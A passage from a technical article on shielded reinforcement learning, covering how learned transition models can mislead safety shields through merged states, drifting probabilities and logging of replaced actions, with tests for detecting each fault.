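| Zigzag, with slippery tiles beside the pits | Little difference from an unshielded agent | In the fourth size, the shielded agent reached the goal after about 7,000 episodes and the unshielded one after about twice as many |
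| Slippery shortcuts | Little difference | Little difference |
| Walls, with slippery tiles farther from the best route | Little difference | In the largest, all shielded runs reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents did not after 30,000 |

Where the shielded agents learned faster, they also fell into fewer pits. But in the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls still varied widely between runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some learned models missed safety-relevant information, but leave the question open. The problem plausibly appeared in the zigzag grid because its best routes pass close to slippery tiles, which makes the estimated probabilities matter more. The experiments did not compare those estimates with the true values, so they cannot show whether changing policies contributed.

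The method does not guarantee safety. IOALERGIA's models converge to the true MDP only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others. Heck and colleagues note that their own shielding could make such learned models provably safe if the models' accuracy were formally guaranteed. A confidence interval around each learned frequency would not provide that guarantee, because it would be calculated on the assumption that the states were merged correctly.

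### Transition probabilities that drift

Drift has the same effect as merging, except that the risk varies with time instead of with a hidden state. If a ramp's risk was 0.01 for 9,000 trips and 0.20 for the next 1,000, the observed frequency is again about 0.029, but the next trip has a risk of 0.20.

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) gives old data less weight. Each time the agent visits a state-action pair, the method multiplies all of that pair's counts by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 for the observed successor. With λ = 0.99, the estimate's precision levels off at about that of 199 equally weighted visits. If the risk jumps from 0.01 to 0.20, the estimate passes 0.15 after about 130 visits on average. It would take 28,000 visits if 10,000 old visits kept their full weight.

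The experiments used λ = 0.3, which gives the latest observation 70% of the weight once the prior has little influence. A single fall would then raise the estimated risk to at least 0.7. That may be acceptable in this application, where shields adjust traffic lights and a mistake makes traffic wait longer. When the traffic pattern changed, the shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with a controller that did not adapt. These results are not evidence about coverage, which the method does not guarantee.

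Their model also treats the traffic-light controller as part of the environment and includes the controller's next command in the next state. If the controller is learning, the transition probabilities change whenever its policy does.

For a valid interval, the designer needs a limit on the speed of the drift. Suppose the risk changes by at most ρ from one visit to the next, and the designer uses only the last w visits. At a planned look, the current risk is then within

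√( ln(2/δ) / (2w) ) + ρ(w + 1)/2

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ. A longer window reduces the first term but increases the second. With ρ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the best window has about 530 visits and the radius is 0.08. More data cannot reduce it further. The corrections for repeated looks still apply, but they divide δ and leave the drift term as it is.

The policy can also change the environment directly, for example if heavy use polishes the ramp and makes it more slippery. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if the environment responds smoothly to how often the agent visits each state and action, repeated retraining with a suitable penalty converges to a stable policy. Data collected under a stable policy describe the environment the agent will keep facing. Until then, each new shield can make the data it was built from out of date. A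 stable policy is not necessarily optimal, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the policies that earlier retraining methods reach as suboptimal.

### Tests that can reveal either fault

A designer can often detect bad merging from the robot's history. If the state is adequate, the robot's earlier route should not help to predict the outcome on the ramp. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a statistical test of this property. In the example, the designer could compare trips that began in the east with trips that began in the west. But if only 10 of 100 trips began in the west, there is an 11% chance that none of those 10 ended in a fall.

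To detect drift, Pranger and colleagues suggest comparing recent transitions with the current model for each pair, or using CUSUM where data are sparse. CUSUM adds up deviations from an expected average and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for historical data and a method for locating the change. The test checks whether the optimal policy has changed, so it could miss a rise in risk that leaves the most rewarding policy the same.

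A designer who keeps checking needs a test that accounts for repeated checks. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) provides tests for Markov chains that limit the chance of a false alarm even when the stopping time depends on the data. An MDP becomes a Markov chain under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, so these tests suit the period between two shield updates. The betting monitors described earlier allow the policy to change. An empty intersection of confidence intervals also gives a warning, but more slowly.

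An alarm after a shield update could be caused by merged states or by drift in the environment. To distinguish them, the designer can temporarily restore the old shield and policy, if that is safe. If the transition frequency then returns to its old value, this suggests merged states; otherwise, it suggests drift. Neither the alarm nor this test can detect a dangerous state that the old policy never visited.

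### Logging the action that the shield replaced

Some shields let the agent propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. If the log pairs the proposed action with the resulting next state, it records the replacement's outcome under the proposed action. An unsafe action then looks safer the more consistently the shield blocks it. Suppose the robot has a 0.20 probability of falling on the ramp, and the shield sends it on the safe detour each time it proposes the ramp. After 100 proposals, the log contains 100 ramp trips without a fall. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the ramp's risk runs from 0 to 0.03, so the next shield allows the ramp.

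Brorholt and colleagues avoid the error by recording the executed action. If the agent chooses only from the allowed actions, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so the error cannot arise. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this design action masking.

Advice on which action to store varies because the answer depends on what the data are for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the agent's value estimates on executed actions. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends proposed actions, because the safety filter can be treated as part of the environment. The agent then learns what happens when it proposes an action, which is consistent as long as the filter stays the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) treats both approaches as legitimate.

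The transition model behind a shield must be estimated from executed actions. Transition probabilities for proposed actions depend on the current shield, so they change at every shield update, just as the risk of a merged state changes with the policy. The log should therefore record both the proposed and the executed action at each step. If an old log has only the proposed actions, the designer can recover the executed ones by rerunning the shield that was active at each step, provided that it did not choose replacements at random.
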